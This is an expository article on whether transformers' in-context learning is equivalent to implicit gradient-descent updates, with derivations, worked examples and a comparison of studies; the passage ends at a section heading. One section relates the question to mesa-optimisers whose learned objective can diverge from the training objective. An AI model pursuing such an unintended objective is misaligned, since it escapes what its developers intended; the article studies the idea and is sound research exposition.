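# Relating activation changes to implicit gradient-descent updates in transformers

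## Activations, weight updates and learning from a prompt

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current large language models. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and on the text in its prompt. One way to get it to do a new task is to train it further on examples, which changes the weights. Another is to put the examples in the prompt, ahead of the question. This changes only the network's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes for each piece of text as it runs. The answers often improve even though the weights stay the same, and researchers call this in-context learning.

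Several groups have argued that learning from a prompt is more similar to learning through weight updates than it appears. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. They argued that examples in a prompt shift the activations much as gradient descent, the standard training method, would have shifted them by changing the weights. Several versions of this claim differ in which model's weights and which training objective they refer to.

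If some version of the gradient-descent account holds, a trained network runs a learning algorithm within a single pass over the prompt, and the theory of gradient descent would help predict what it learns from examples and how quickly. If none holds, the examples may do something more modest, such as indicating which familiar task is wanted. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook, treats in-context learning as learning during inference, but that term doesn't specify the mechanism. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) lists the proposed explanations: Bayesian inference about a hidden task, attention components that continue earlier patterns, gradient descent, ridge regression (a penalised form of least squares), and a low-rank weight change induced by the context. *Learning without training*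 (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanisms as largely unknown.

### Inside a transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector called its embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call each token's running vector the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in, so the stream is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. An early contribution persists unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

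A transformer layer has two parts, an attention layer and then an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query vector $q$. To update token $t$, it takes the dot product of that token's query vector with the key of every available token $j$, turns the products into positive weights that add up to one, and sums the values with those weights:

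$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

This formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and the original transformer had eight per layer.

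The MLP layer works on each token separately. In its original form it multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of 512 numbers and expanded them to 2,048 inside each feed-forward layer. Models also rescale their vectors at each layer, which these formulas leave out.

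An activation is any vector that the network computes for a token at a given layer, such as an attention output, an MLP output, or the residual stream. The MLP handles tokens one at a time, so text at one position can affect the activations at another only through attention. Examples placed before a question can change the question's activations this way, but the question cannot change theirs because language models block attention to later tokens.

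### What gradient descent does to a weight matrix

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's output is. For a language model this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token: about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, about 0.11 if it was 0.9. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step the opposite way:

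$$\Delta W = -\eta\, \nabla_W L$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In linear regression, one can solve for the best weights directly. *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (Alasmary, 2026) explains that this is not possible in a deep network, because the weights sit inside nested nonlinear functions and no algebraic formula isolates them. Gradient descent doesn't need such a formula, because it only evaluates the gradient at the current weights.

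Backpropagation does that efficiently. It starts from the loss and works back through the layers, computing an error signal for each one. This signal is the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's output before any nonlinearity. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) gives the recursion for an ordinary network. A unit's error signal is the sum of the next layer's error signals, each weighted by the strength of the connection, multiplied by the unit's sensitivity to its input. A layer's error signal therefore depends on the later layers, which have already run when backpropagation starts.

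Now take one weight matrix $W$ that turns an input vector $a$ into $z = Wa$. The entry $W_{jk}$ affects the loss only through $z_j$, and it affects $z_j$ in proportion to $a_k$. If $\delta_j$ is the error signal for $z_j$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{jk}} = \delta_j\, a_k, \qquad\text{or, for the whole matrix,}\qquad \nabla_W L = \delta\, a^{\top}$$

$\delta a^\top$ is an outer product, a table in which each entry is one number from $\delta$ times one number from $a$. In Alasmary's example network, the last weight matrix has three rows and four columns, and seven numbers (three error signals and four inputs) determine all twelve entries of its gradient. Every row of the gradient is a multiple of the same vector $a$, which is what it means for a matrix to have rank one.

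With many examples the losses add up, and so do the gradients. In a transformer the sum runs over tokens too, since the same matrix acts on every token:

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i \delta_i\, a_i^{\top}$$

Dai and colleagues write the same sum with $-\eta$ already folded into the error signals. (If the loss is an average over examples, as in Alasmary's derivation, a further factor of one over the number of examples appears, and one can absorb it into $\eta$.)

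A small case shows what such an update does. Start with a two-by-two matrix of zeros, the input $a = (1, 2)$ and the target $(1, -1)$, and let the loss be half the squared distance between output and target. The output is $(0, 0)$, so the error signal, output minus target, is $(-1, 1)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ one step gives

$$\Delta W = -0.1 \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 \\ -0.1 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

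The same input now yields $(0.5, -0.5)$, halfway to the target. The output for a different input, $(2, 0)$, also changes, from zero to $(0.2, -0.2)$, although the update never used that input. The output for $(2, -1)$ does not change. In general, the update shifts the output for a new input $a'$ by $-\eta\,\delta\,(a \cdot a')$, so the shift is proportional to the dot product of the training input and the new one. Attention also sums vectors using weights computed from dot products, and Dai and colleagues based their argument on this similarity.

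Fine-tuning is gradient descent on a pretrained model, usually with far fewer examples than in pretraining and for one task. One can then use the changed model without showing it the examples again. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that fine-tuning takes more computation than prompting an unchanged model, because it requires computing gradients.

### The same examples in a prompt

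*A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) formally defines in-context learning. The model receives a context $C$ followed by a new input $x$, called the query. The context contains worked examples, called demonstrations, and sometimes an instruction. The model scores each candidate answer given $C$ and $x$ and predicts the one with the highest score, without any change to its parameters.

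For sentiment classification, with a template that Dai and colleagues used for reviews, a prompt with two demonstrations could look like this:

> Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Review: Dull from start to finish. Sentiment: Negative
>
> Review: The jokes fall flat in the very first scene. Sentiment:

The model compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word. Without the first two lines, the prompt contains the same query but no demonstrations, which is called the zero-shot setting.

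The difference can be large. On MR, a set of reviews, Dai and colleagues measured 65.9% accuracy for a 1.3-billion-parameter model zero-shot and 89.0% with up to 32 demonstrations. Fine-tuning on the same demonstrations gave 73.0%. Both improved figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the demonstrations (the best of seven random draws) and the learning rate by accuracy on the same validation data they used for the reported results. To keep the comparison close, they also limited fine-tuning to one step per example and to the matrices that produce keys and values, so the gap between 73.0% and 89.0% does not show that fine-tuning is weaker in general.

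Skianis and Likas restricted fine-tuning less than Dai and colleagues did. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on six word tasks such as antonyms and capital cities. Zero-shot, the model averaged 0.3%, usually because it copied the input. Sixteen demonstrations in the prompt raised the average to 89.3%. Four gradient-based methods, with settings tuned on separate data, reached between 86.5% and 88.2% from the same sixteen examples. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the restrictions, but the results suggest that the gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning depends heavily on how one fine-tunes.

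Accuracy says nothing about what happened inside. For that one runs the model twice on the same query, once with the demonstrations and once without, and subtracts. If $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for a chosen token of the query, the context-induced change is

$$\Delta h_\ell = h_\ell(C, x) - h_\ell(x)$$

Researchers usually choose the last token, here the colon after "Sentiment", because the model predicts the label from that position. Dai and colleagues subtract attention outputs, while Skianis and Likas subtract residual streams. Dherin and colleagues call the difference at the attention output a context vector. They stress that the model never computes this vector in any single pass, since it is a counterfactual quantity obtained by comparing two runs.

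The context-induced change in activations also reflects more than whatever the model has learned about sentiment. The demonstrations push the query further along in the sequence, which alters the activations even before the first layer in models that add position information to the embeddings, as Vaswani and colleagues did. They also show the model the task format and the permitted labels. Skianis and Likas cite earlier evidence that much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from showing this format and these labels, and a zero-shot model that scores near zero because it copies its input is consistent with that evidence. The change therefore combines several effects, and a resemblance to gradient descent could come from any of them.

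### Putting the two changes in the same unit

Given the same examples, prompting changes a model's activations, while gradient descent changes its weights. The question is whether these changes are equivalent, but we can't directly subtract one from the other. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the context-induced change at one layer is a list of 896 numbers specific to one query. Full fine-tuning can change all 494 million parameters, and those changes apply to every later input.

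An activation change and a weight update can be compared in two ways. The first is to convert the activation change into a weight change that would have had the same effect on the query. Dherin and colleagues call such an update implicit because it is never computed, though the model's output is the same as if it had been applied. The second is to start with an explicit gradient update, computed by backpropagation from a loss on the demonstrations, and convert it into an activation change by running the fine-tuned model on the bare query and subtracting the original model's activation. Dai and colleagues did this and obtained two vectors of the same dimension, measured from the same zero-shot starting point.

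The usual score for two such vectors $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose the demonstrations move a two-dimensional activation by $(3, 4)$ and fine-tuning moves it by $(4, 3)$. The dot product is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$. If fine-tuning instead moved the activation by $(-4, 3)$, which is at a right angle to $(3, 4)$, the cosine would be 0, and for $(-3, -4)$ it would be −1. For $(40, 30)$ the cosine would still be 0.96, even though that change is ten times too long. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so it can be high even when the learning rate is very wrong.

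In 896 dimensions, unlike in two, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically around ±0.03. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore well above chance, but it still means an angle of about 78 degrees, and the component of one vector along the other accounts for only 4% of its squared length. Whether 0.2 counts as a match depends on the baseline, and random vectors are the easiest baseline to beat.

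Even a high cosine does not identify the algorithm. Skianis and Likas had frontier language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B by hand so that it would do a task without demonstrations. The frontier models could not compute gradients. Their edits changed the residual stream after the last layer, and these changes had cosines of 0.67 to 0.87 with the context-induced change, compared with 0.72 to 0.82 for models trained by gradient descent. Skianis and Likas conclude that the score shows that an update has a similar end result to in-context learning, which any accurate update would tend to have.

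## Deciding which gradient descent is being compared

Different versions of gradient descent can give quite different answers from the same examples. Suppose a model with a single weight $w$ predicts $wx$ and is given two demonstrations, $(x, y) = (1, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$. The weight starts at $w = 0$, the loss is half the mean squared error, and the learning rate is 0.2. One step on both examples together moves the weight to 0.6, so the prediction for a query of $x = 3$ is 1.8. A second step raises the prediction to 2.7. Taking one step on each example in turn instead gives 2.64, or 3.12 in the reverse order. With many steps on both examples together, the prediction approaches 3.6, the least-squares answer.

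Suppose a transformer outputs 2.7 after seeing these demonstrations. That matches two steps at a learning rate of 0.2 or one step at 0.3, and is close to the result of taking the examples in turn. Anyone who chooses the procedure after seeing the output will probably find one that fits, so a fair test requires choosing it beforehand. With a language model, the first choice is which model's weights the gradient descent is supposed to change.

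### Three readings of "gradient descent in activation space"

Researchers sometimes describe in-context learning as "gradient descent in activation space" to distinguish it from training, which changes the weights. The phrase has at least three meanings.

It can mean that the activations encode the weights of a small model, which the transformer's layers train as they run. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that receive input-output pairs from a linear function and must predict the output for a new input. The small model is $y = Wx$, and one gradient step on its squared error changes it by

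$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W x_i - y_i)\, x_i^{\top}$$

In most of their experiments, each input had ten numbers and each output had one, so $W$ had ten entries. The transformer does not need to represent $W$ explicitly to make a prediction. In the one-weight example above, the prediction after one step is $0.1 \times (2 \cdot 1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 2 \cdot 3) = 1.8$. This is a sum over the demonstrations of label times input times query, which attention can compute. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) use the term fast weights for the small model's parameters, which are specific to one sequence and exist only in the transformer's short-term memory.

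The phrase can also mean that the activations themselves move downhill on a loss, with no second model involved. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, worked this out for residual networks, image classifiers in which each block adds its output $F(h)$ to the running activation $h$, as transformer layers do. If the addition is small, the loss after it is approximately

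$$\mathcal{L}(h + F(h)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + F(h) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

If a block lowers the loss, its update should therefore have a negative dot product with the gradient. In four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative for every block, and more negative in later blocks. This is weaker evidence of gradient descent than it may seem, because any small change that lowers the loss must lie within 90 degrees of the downhill direction, whatever computation produced it. The measurement also concerns how a network refines its answer to one image, with no demonstrations to learn from.

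Two recent papers apply this reading to transformers, with an energy in place of the prediction loss. *YuriiFormer* (2026) treats attention as a gradient step on an energy that depends on pairs of tokens, and the MLP as a step on an energy that depends on each token alone. *NRGPT* (2025) presents a variant of GPT with the descent built in. In its simplest setting, each new token starts at the embedding of the previous one, and the forward pass moves it to lower energy by explicit gradient descent. Neither paper's energy has to measure how well the model fits the examples in a prompt, so a transformer could lower that energy without in-context learning.

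In the remaining meaning, the one behind implicit fine-tuning, the activations change as if someone had updated the transformer's own weights on the demonstrations. Dai and colleagues rewrote attention to the demonstrations as a change to a weight matrix, with value vectors in place of the error signals in a real gradient. They call these vectors "meta-gradients", explicitly by analogy. The rewriting includes no loss and works for linear attention with any weights, including random ones, so it can't establish that the change resembles a training update. Evidence for that resemblance has to come from comparing the change with actual fine-tuning.

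### Small models and the transformer itself

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) use the name "strong ICL-GD correspondence" for the hypothesis that in-context learning mimics fine-tuning of the model itself. They argue that papers on synthetic regression tasks and the work of Dai and colleagues use "gradient descent" in incompatible ways. In the regression papers, gradient descent trains a shallow function, usually a linear one, and the gradient has a short formula like the one above. In Dai and colleagues' work, it trains the transformer itself, and computing the gradient takes full backpropagation.

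This matters because, in a forward pass, a layer receives information only from the layers before it, a restriction Deutch and colleagues call layer causality. The regression formula uses the inputs, the labels and the small model's current predictions, all of which earlier layers can supply. The gradient for one of the transformer's own layers also depends on the layers after it, which have not run yet. Training might build some estimate of the later layers' effects into a layer's weights, but that would be a further assumption, which tests of the strong correspondence have to make and tests of a small linear model usually don't.

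However, the small model need not be linear. Deutch and colleagues cite work by Panigrahi and colleagues showing that a transformer can carry out the backward pass of a smaller transformer within its own forward pass. They know of no indication that real models do this.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) wanted to compare prompting with gradient descent on both the whole network and an implicit sub-model. They could not feasibly try every subset of the parameters, so, guided by the regression papers, they fine-tuned the matrix that produces value vectors in one middle or one late layer. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, that matrix contains the small model's starting weights, but the updated weights exist only through their effect on the activations, and the loss is squared error on the small model's predictions.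 Fine-tuning a language model's value matrix on next-word prediction is therefore a reasonable test of whether prompting resembles a restricted form of fine-tuning, but a mismatch provides little evidence about whether the activations encode some other model.

### Some weights or any pretrained model

Shen and colleagues also separate two hypotheses by how widely they apply. Under Hypothesis 1, in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any transformer weights produced by self-supervised pretraining and for any well-defined task. Under Hypothesis 2, for a given task, some transformer weights make the two equivalent. Both hypotheses allow gradient descent on the whole model or on a sub-model.

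For the whole model, their definition of equivalence is

$$M_{\Theta_0}(S_1, \dots, S_N, x) = M_{\Theta_S}(x)$$

On the left, the model with its original weights $\Theta_0$ receives the demonstrations $S_1$ to $S_N$ and then the query $x$. On the right, the model receives only the query, but has the weights $\Theta_S$ that the optimiser reached by training on those demonstrations. The two outputs must agree for every set of demonstrations and every query.

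Hypothesis 2 is about what the architecture can express, and there is good evidence for it. Dherin and colleagues show that in a simplified linear setting the implicit weight update is exactly one least-squares gradient step on all the examples, and they describe the result as an existence proof. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) proves a similar theorem for classification. For a classifier with $N$ outputs and $N^n$ input features, some transformer with depth on the order of $\log n$ can emulate on the order of $\log n$ gradient steps. Neither theorem shows that training on ordinary text would arrive at such weights, and a transformer can also express many other ways of using examples.

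Experiments that train the weights also show that training can find the solution. According to Shen and colleagues, however, the usual experiments still differ from language-model pretraining in two ways. Every training sequence is a list of input-output pairs followed by a query, and the pairs come from the same family of tasks that the researchers later test on. These models are therefore trained directly for in-context learning, whereas a language model develops the ability while being trained to continue text.

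The tasks also differ. A regression prompt contains all the data the model needs, and the task is clear. A language model given a list of countries and capitals has very likely already learned the next capital, and the demonstrations may only show which task is wanted, as Shen and colleagues suggest. Describing this as gradient descent would require specifying the input vectors, the targets and the loss.

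In their later paper, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers only to predict the next element of a sequence and still found evidence of a gradient-based learning mechanism spanning several layers. The sequences came from simulated dynamical systems, such as one in which a fixed random matrix updates the state at each step. This result at least partly answers the objection that the training objective was artificial, but the objection about the range of tasks remains.

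Both sides acknowledge that the broad claims go beyond their evidence. In their first paper, von Oswald and colleagues hypothesise that in-context learning works by gradient-based optimisation whenever transformers train on autoregressive tasks (predicting what comes next). They also expect their findings on attention-only models to explain a limited part of a complex process, and say their mechanism may be one of many. Shen and colleagues concede that Hypothesis 1 may be too strong, and that a more reasonable version might restrict the tasks or the number of demonstrations. One counterexample would refute Hypothesis 1 as stated, but gradient descent might still describe some pretrained models on some tasks.

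### The loss, the order and the number of steps

The loss determines the error signal, and the studies use different losses. The regression studies use squared error, and the classification studies usually use cross-entropy, the negative log probability that language models also train on. Both losses give an error signal of prediction minus target, but with cross-entropy the prediction is a softmax probability. This is one reason linear attention alone can't reproduce that error signal exactly. The construction in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* uses MLP layers to approximate the nonlinear part.

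One must also decide which tokens the language model's loss covers. Shen and colleagues computed the loss only on the label, given the preceding text. A loss on the full demonstration would also train the model to predict the words of a film review, which might matter for learning the reviews' style but has little to do with sentiment.

The comparison also depends on how the optimiser processes the examples. Full-batch gradient descent sums the gradients of all the examples before updating the weights, so their order has no effect. A language model's answers do depend on the order of its demonstrations, and Shen and colleagues argue from this that in-context learning cannot be full-batch gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues accept the argument but reply that gradient descent on one example at a time is sensitive to order, and that Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned this way. The opening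 example supports them, since the prediction changed from 2.64 to 3.12 when the order changed. Sensitivity to order therefore rules out the full-batch version of the claim. For the other versions, the question is whether order affects in-context learning and gradient descent by the same amount and in the same direction.

The number of steps varies even more. In the regression experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, each attention layer corresponds to one step, so $K$ layers correspond to $K$ steps. Dai and colleagues took one step per demonstration. Shen and colleagues made 200 passes over one to eight demonstrations so that training would converge. After a single small step, a model fits the examples slightly better, while after 200 passes it may have memorised them. Prompting may therefore match the effect of a single step even if it doesn't match the effect of 200 passes.

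Finally, the steps can be plain or preconditioned. Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate in every direction. Preconditioned gradient descent first multiplies the gradient by a matrix $P$:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, \nabla_W L \, P$$

A good choice of $P$ makes steps longer in directions where the loss curves gently and shorter where it curves steeply. In the one-weight example, $P$ is a single number. The curvature is the mean of $x^2$, which is 2.5, so setting $P = 1/2.5$ and $\eta = 1$ moves the weight from 0 to 1.2 in one step. The prediction is then 3.6, the same as after a very long run of plain gradient descent.

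*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a theoretical result by Ahn and colleagues that a transformer trained to its optimum in the regression setting performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent. The preconditioner $P$ could reflect the kind of data the model saw in training, and could also depend on the current prompt. In their later paper, von Oswald and colleagues show that a stack of linear attention layers can approximate the inverse of a matrix built from the inputs in the context, after which one gradient step gives the solution to regularised least squares. Preconditioning is a standard technique, so there is nothing suspicious about a trained network using it. But a researcher who can choose $P$ freely after seeing the results can match many more models than one who has to use plain gradient descent, so a match is weaker evidence unless something else, such as the trained weights,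 confirms $P$.

### What has to match

The least demanding test compares outputs. Shen and colleagues use the term "algorithmic equivalence", but their definition covers only the model's outputs. Comparing outputs can refute a claim of equivalence, because two procedures that give different outputs can't be the same procedure with the same settings. Matching outputs are weaker evidence, because a program that solves least squares directly and one that takes thousands of gradient steps will give the same answer.

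Comparing the activations at each layer is a stricter test, and it assumes that the two processes correspond layer by layer. Deutch and colleagues point out that the usual scores only cover the case in which every layer applies gradient descent to itself in a specific way. If only some layers did the learning, or if several layers together performed one step, the scores could be low even though the model was running gradient descent.

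The most demanding test is to locate the computation itself by finding where the model represents the error, what multiplies the error by the input, and where the result goes. This is feasible in small linear models because researchers can compare the trained weights with weights that provably implement a gradient step.

### What this has to do with mesa-optimisation

The claim attracted attention in AI safety because of the concept of a mesa-optimiser, from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent on a network's weights is one example. If the trained network is also an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser and its objective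 the mesa-objective. The objective used in training is the base objective.

Whether something is an optimiser depends on its internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but doesn't search for ways to do so. They worry that a network might optimise when nobody intended it to, or optimise for the wrong thing. An agent trained in mazes where every door was red might have learned to reach either doors or red objects, and the difference would show only in a maze with blue doors.

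von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained transformers as mesa-optimisers. The search space is the set of possible small models, and the mesa-objective is the error on the demonstrations in the prompt. This can differ from the base objective, which is the error on the query. If the demonstrations contain wrong labels, for instance, fitting them better can make the answer worse.

Whether these transformers meet the definition is debatable. A linear attention layer that performs a gradient step on squared error has that step fixed in its weights, with no separate representation of the loss that one could swap for, say, absolute error. If it counts as an optimiser just because its output matches an optimiser's, then almost any program counts, since one can always find some function that its output maximises. On the other hand, the layer does improve a model's fit to new data each time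 it runs, and a stack of layers can do so repeatedly. A network that can be given different objectives would more clearly meet the definition.

If a language model ran gradient descent on its prompt, this would show that ordinary training can produce an optimisation process that nobody designed, which is one of the possibilities Hubinger and colleagues raised. It would not show that the model plans or has goals concerning the world, because the objective in these papers is prediction error on a sequence, which does not depend on the consequences of the model's outputs. A negative result would not rule out mesa-optimisation either, because a network could search in some way other than gradient descent. The implicit fine-tuning claim has the weakest connection to mesa-optimisation, because a prompt could have the same effect as a weight update without anything inside the model having searched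 for that update.

### The choices and their assumptions

| Choice | Option | Assumption it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Whose weights change | All of the transformer's own | A layer's activations can reflect a gradient that depends on later layers |
| | Only the key and value projections | The demonstrations act as if they changed these matrices and no others |
| | A small model encoded in the activations | Earlier layers arrange the prompt into inputs and targets, and researchers can identify the small model |
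| Loss | Squared error | The task has numerical targets |
| | Cross-entropy on the labels | The demonstrations teach only how to answer |
| | Next-token loss on whole demonstrations | They also teach the wording of the inputs |
| Use of examples | All in one batch | Their order has no effect |
| | One at a time | Each example acts on a model that the earlier ones have already changed |
| Number of steps | One per layer | The layers do the same kind of work in sequence |
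| | One per demonstration | The model uses each demonstration once |
| | Until convergence | The model fits the demonstrations as closely as it can |
| Form of the step | Plain | One learning rate suits every direction |
| | Preconditioned | The model has information about curvature, and the tester can specify it independently |
| What must match | Outputs | Different algorithms with the same answers count as equivalent |
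| | Activations at each layer | The layers of the two processes line up |
| | The computation itself | Researchers can read the algorithm from the weights and activations |
| Range of the claim | Some weights, for a given task | None about what pretraining produces |
| | Any pretrained model, any task | Ordinary pretraining always leads to gradient descent |

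## Converting an activation change into an equivalent weight update

Converting an activation change caused by context into an implicit weight update requires choosing which weight matrix to update. Dai and colleagues put the update inside the attention layer, which required them to simplify attention. Dherin and colleagues put it in the first matrix of the MLP, so they could leave attention unchanged.

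### Attention as a trained linear layer

Dai and colleagues' construction starts from the gradient update derived earlier, a sum of outer products $e_i x_i^{\top}$, where $x_i$ is a training input and $e_i$ is its error signal multiplied by $-\eta$. Applying the trained matrix to a new input $x$ gives

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^{\top}\Big)x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The left side is the primal form of the layer. It needs only the final matrix, so one can discard the training examples. The right side is the dual form, which keeps every example and compares each one with the new input.

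The sum on the right is attention without the softmax, as Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*. The training inputs are the keys, the error signals are the values, and the new input is the query. Irie et al. trace the mathematics to work on the perceptron by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964, and use the dual form to see which training examples contribute to a network's prediction.

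Dai and colleagues run the argument in reverse. Let $X'$ hold the activations of the demonstration tokens and $X$ those of the query's own tokens. If one removes the softmax and the scaling factor, a head's output for the query vector $q$ is a sum over all tokens, which splits into two parts:

$$W_V X (W_K X)^{\top} q + W_V X' (W_K X')^{\top} q = \Big(W_{\text{ZSL}} + \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big) q$$

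$W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is $W_V X (W_K X)^{\top}$, the matrix that gives the zero-shot output. The sum runs over the demonstration tokens, and each token adds the outer product of its value and key, just as each training example in gradient descent adds the outer product of its error signal and input.

Suppose two demonstration tokens have keys $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ and values $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the query is $(1, 2)$. The dot products of the keys with the query are 1 and 3, so attention adds $(2, 0) + 3 \times (0, 1) = (2, 3)$. The outer products of each value with its key add up to a matrix with rows $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and multiplying it by $(1, 2)$ also gives $(2, 3)$. The tokens can't be recovered from the matrix, because keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ with values $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ give the same one. Irie and colleagues make the same point about trained layers, whose weight matrices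 can always be decomposed into other sets of keys and values.

The matrix that receives the update, $W_{\text{ZSL}}$, is also not one of the model's weights. The layer would have to compute it from the query's own tokens, so it differs from one query to the next. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, tried to move the demonstrations into new key and value matrices. For every query, these would have to produce the same sum of key-value products from the query's tokens alone as the old matrices produce from the whole prompt. In general, no such matrices exist. If the query's activations were all zero, the new sum would be zero, but the old one would still contain the demonstrations' contribution. They therefore added a matrix to the layer to store that contribution.

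The fine-tuning that Dai and colleagues used for comparison updated only the key and value matrices. Such an update changes how the layer processes the query's tokens, but it cannot in general supply the separate term that the demonstrations add. So even in linear attention, the implicit and explicit updates have different forms, and only an experiment can show whether their effects are similar.

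The split is less clean in later layers. The query's tokens have already attended to the demonstrations by then, so $X$ and $q$ differ from their values in a zero-shot run. The sum of outer products covers what the query takes directly from the demonstrations at that layer and omits what it took from them in earlier layers.

### What removing the softmax costs

Dai and colleagues removed the softmax "for ease of qualitative analysis". Real attention weights a token by the exponential of its score, and an exponential is not linear in $q$. One can still write it as a dot product by replacing each vector with a longer one. For single numbers $k$ and $q$,

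$$e^{kq} = 1 + kq + \frac{(kq)^2}{2} + \dots = \Big(1,\, k,\, \tfrac{k^2}{\sqrt{2}},\, \dots\Big) \cdot \Big(1,\, q,\, \tfrac{q^2}{\sqrt{2}},\, \dots\Big)$$

*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (Ren and Liu, 2023) uses the general version, a function $\phi$ for which $e^{k \cdot q} = \phi(k) \cdot \phi(q)$. The outer products become $v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}$, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. However, the updated matrix now acts on $\phi(q)$, which is infinitely long unless it is approximated, and the transformer has no weight matrix of that shape.

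The softmax also makes the weights add up to one, so attention to the demonstrations reduces attention to the query's own tokens. Let $\lambda$ be the share of attention that goes to the demonstrations, $o_C$ the average of their values under the softmax weights, and $o_x$ the output from the query's tokens alone. With the layer's inputs held fixed, the output is $(1-\lambda)\,o_x + \lambda\,o_C$, and the change is

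$$d = \lambda\,(o_C - o_x)$$

If the demonstrations receive three quarters of the softmax attention, only a quarter of the zero-shot output remains. In linear attention, all of it would remain and the demonstrations' contribution would be added to it. Each extra demonstration also reduces the weight of all the earlier ones, so the total update can't be calculated by adding up a fixed update for each demonstration. The linear account is therefore likely to be least accurate when the demonstrations receive most of the layer's attention.

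### When values count as gradients

Dai and colleagues' "meta-gradients" are only an analogy, because their rewriting of attention includes no loss. Ren and Liu make the same criticism and add that the rewriting doesn't specify the training data either.

They fill the gap for one softmax attention layer. Their training inputs are the demonstration keys, the labels are the demonstration values, and the loss for a matrix $W$ is

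$$L(W) = -\frac{1}{\eta D} \sum_i v_i^{\top}\, W \phi(k_i)$$

A single gradient step on this loss reproduces the layer's output exactly, but only if $D$ equals the softmax's normalising sum. That sum differs between queries, so each query has its own loss.

The loss is also linear in $W$, so its gradient, $-\frac{1}{\eta D}\sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}$, doesn't depend on $W$. A second step would therefore be exactly as large as the first, whereas with squared error the error signal shrinks as the fit improves. With further steps, the loss would keep falling without ever reaching a minimum. Such a loss exists for any keys and values, including those of an untrained layer, so the theorem specifies a loss but doesn't show that the layer learns anything useful by lowering it.

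A single step can be the same under such a loss as under a more meaningful one. If the weights start at zero, every prediction is zero, so the error signal under squared error is minus the label. The step then matches the one under Ren and Liu's loss up to a constant. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) also starts from zero weights, and proves that attention with a kernel in place of the softmax can perform one gradient step on cross-entropy for classification. In this construction the task determines the loss and the value matrix extracts the class labels, so the values correspond to a real gradient. However, this is another existence proof. To establish more than an analogy for a pretrained model, one would have to show that its value vectors track the errors of a loss chosen in advance.

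### The rank-one patch

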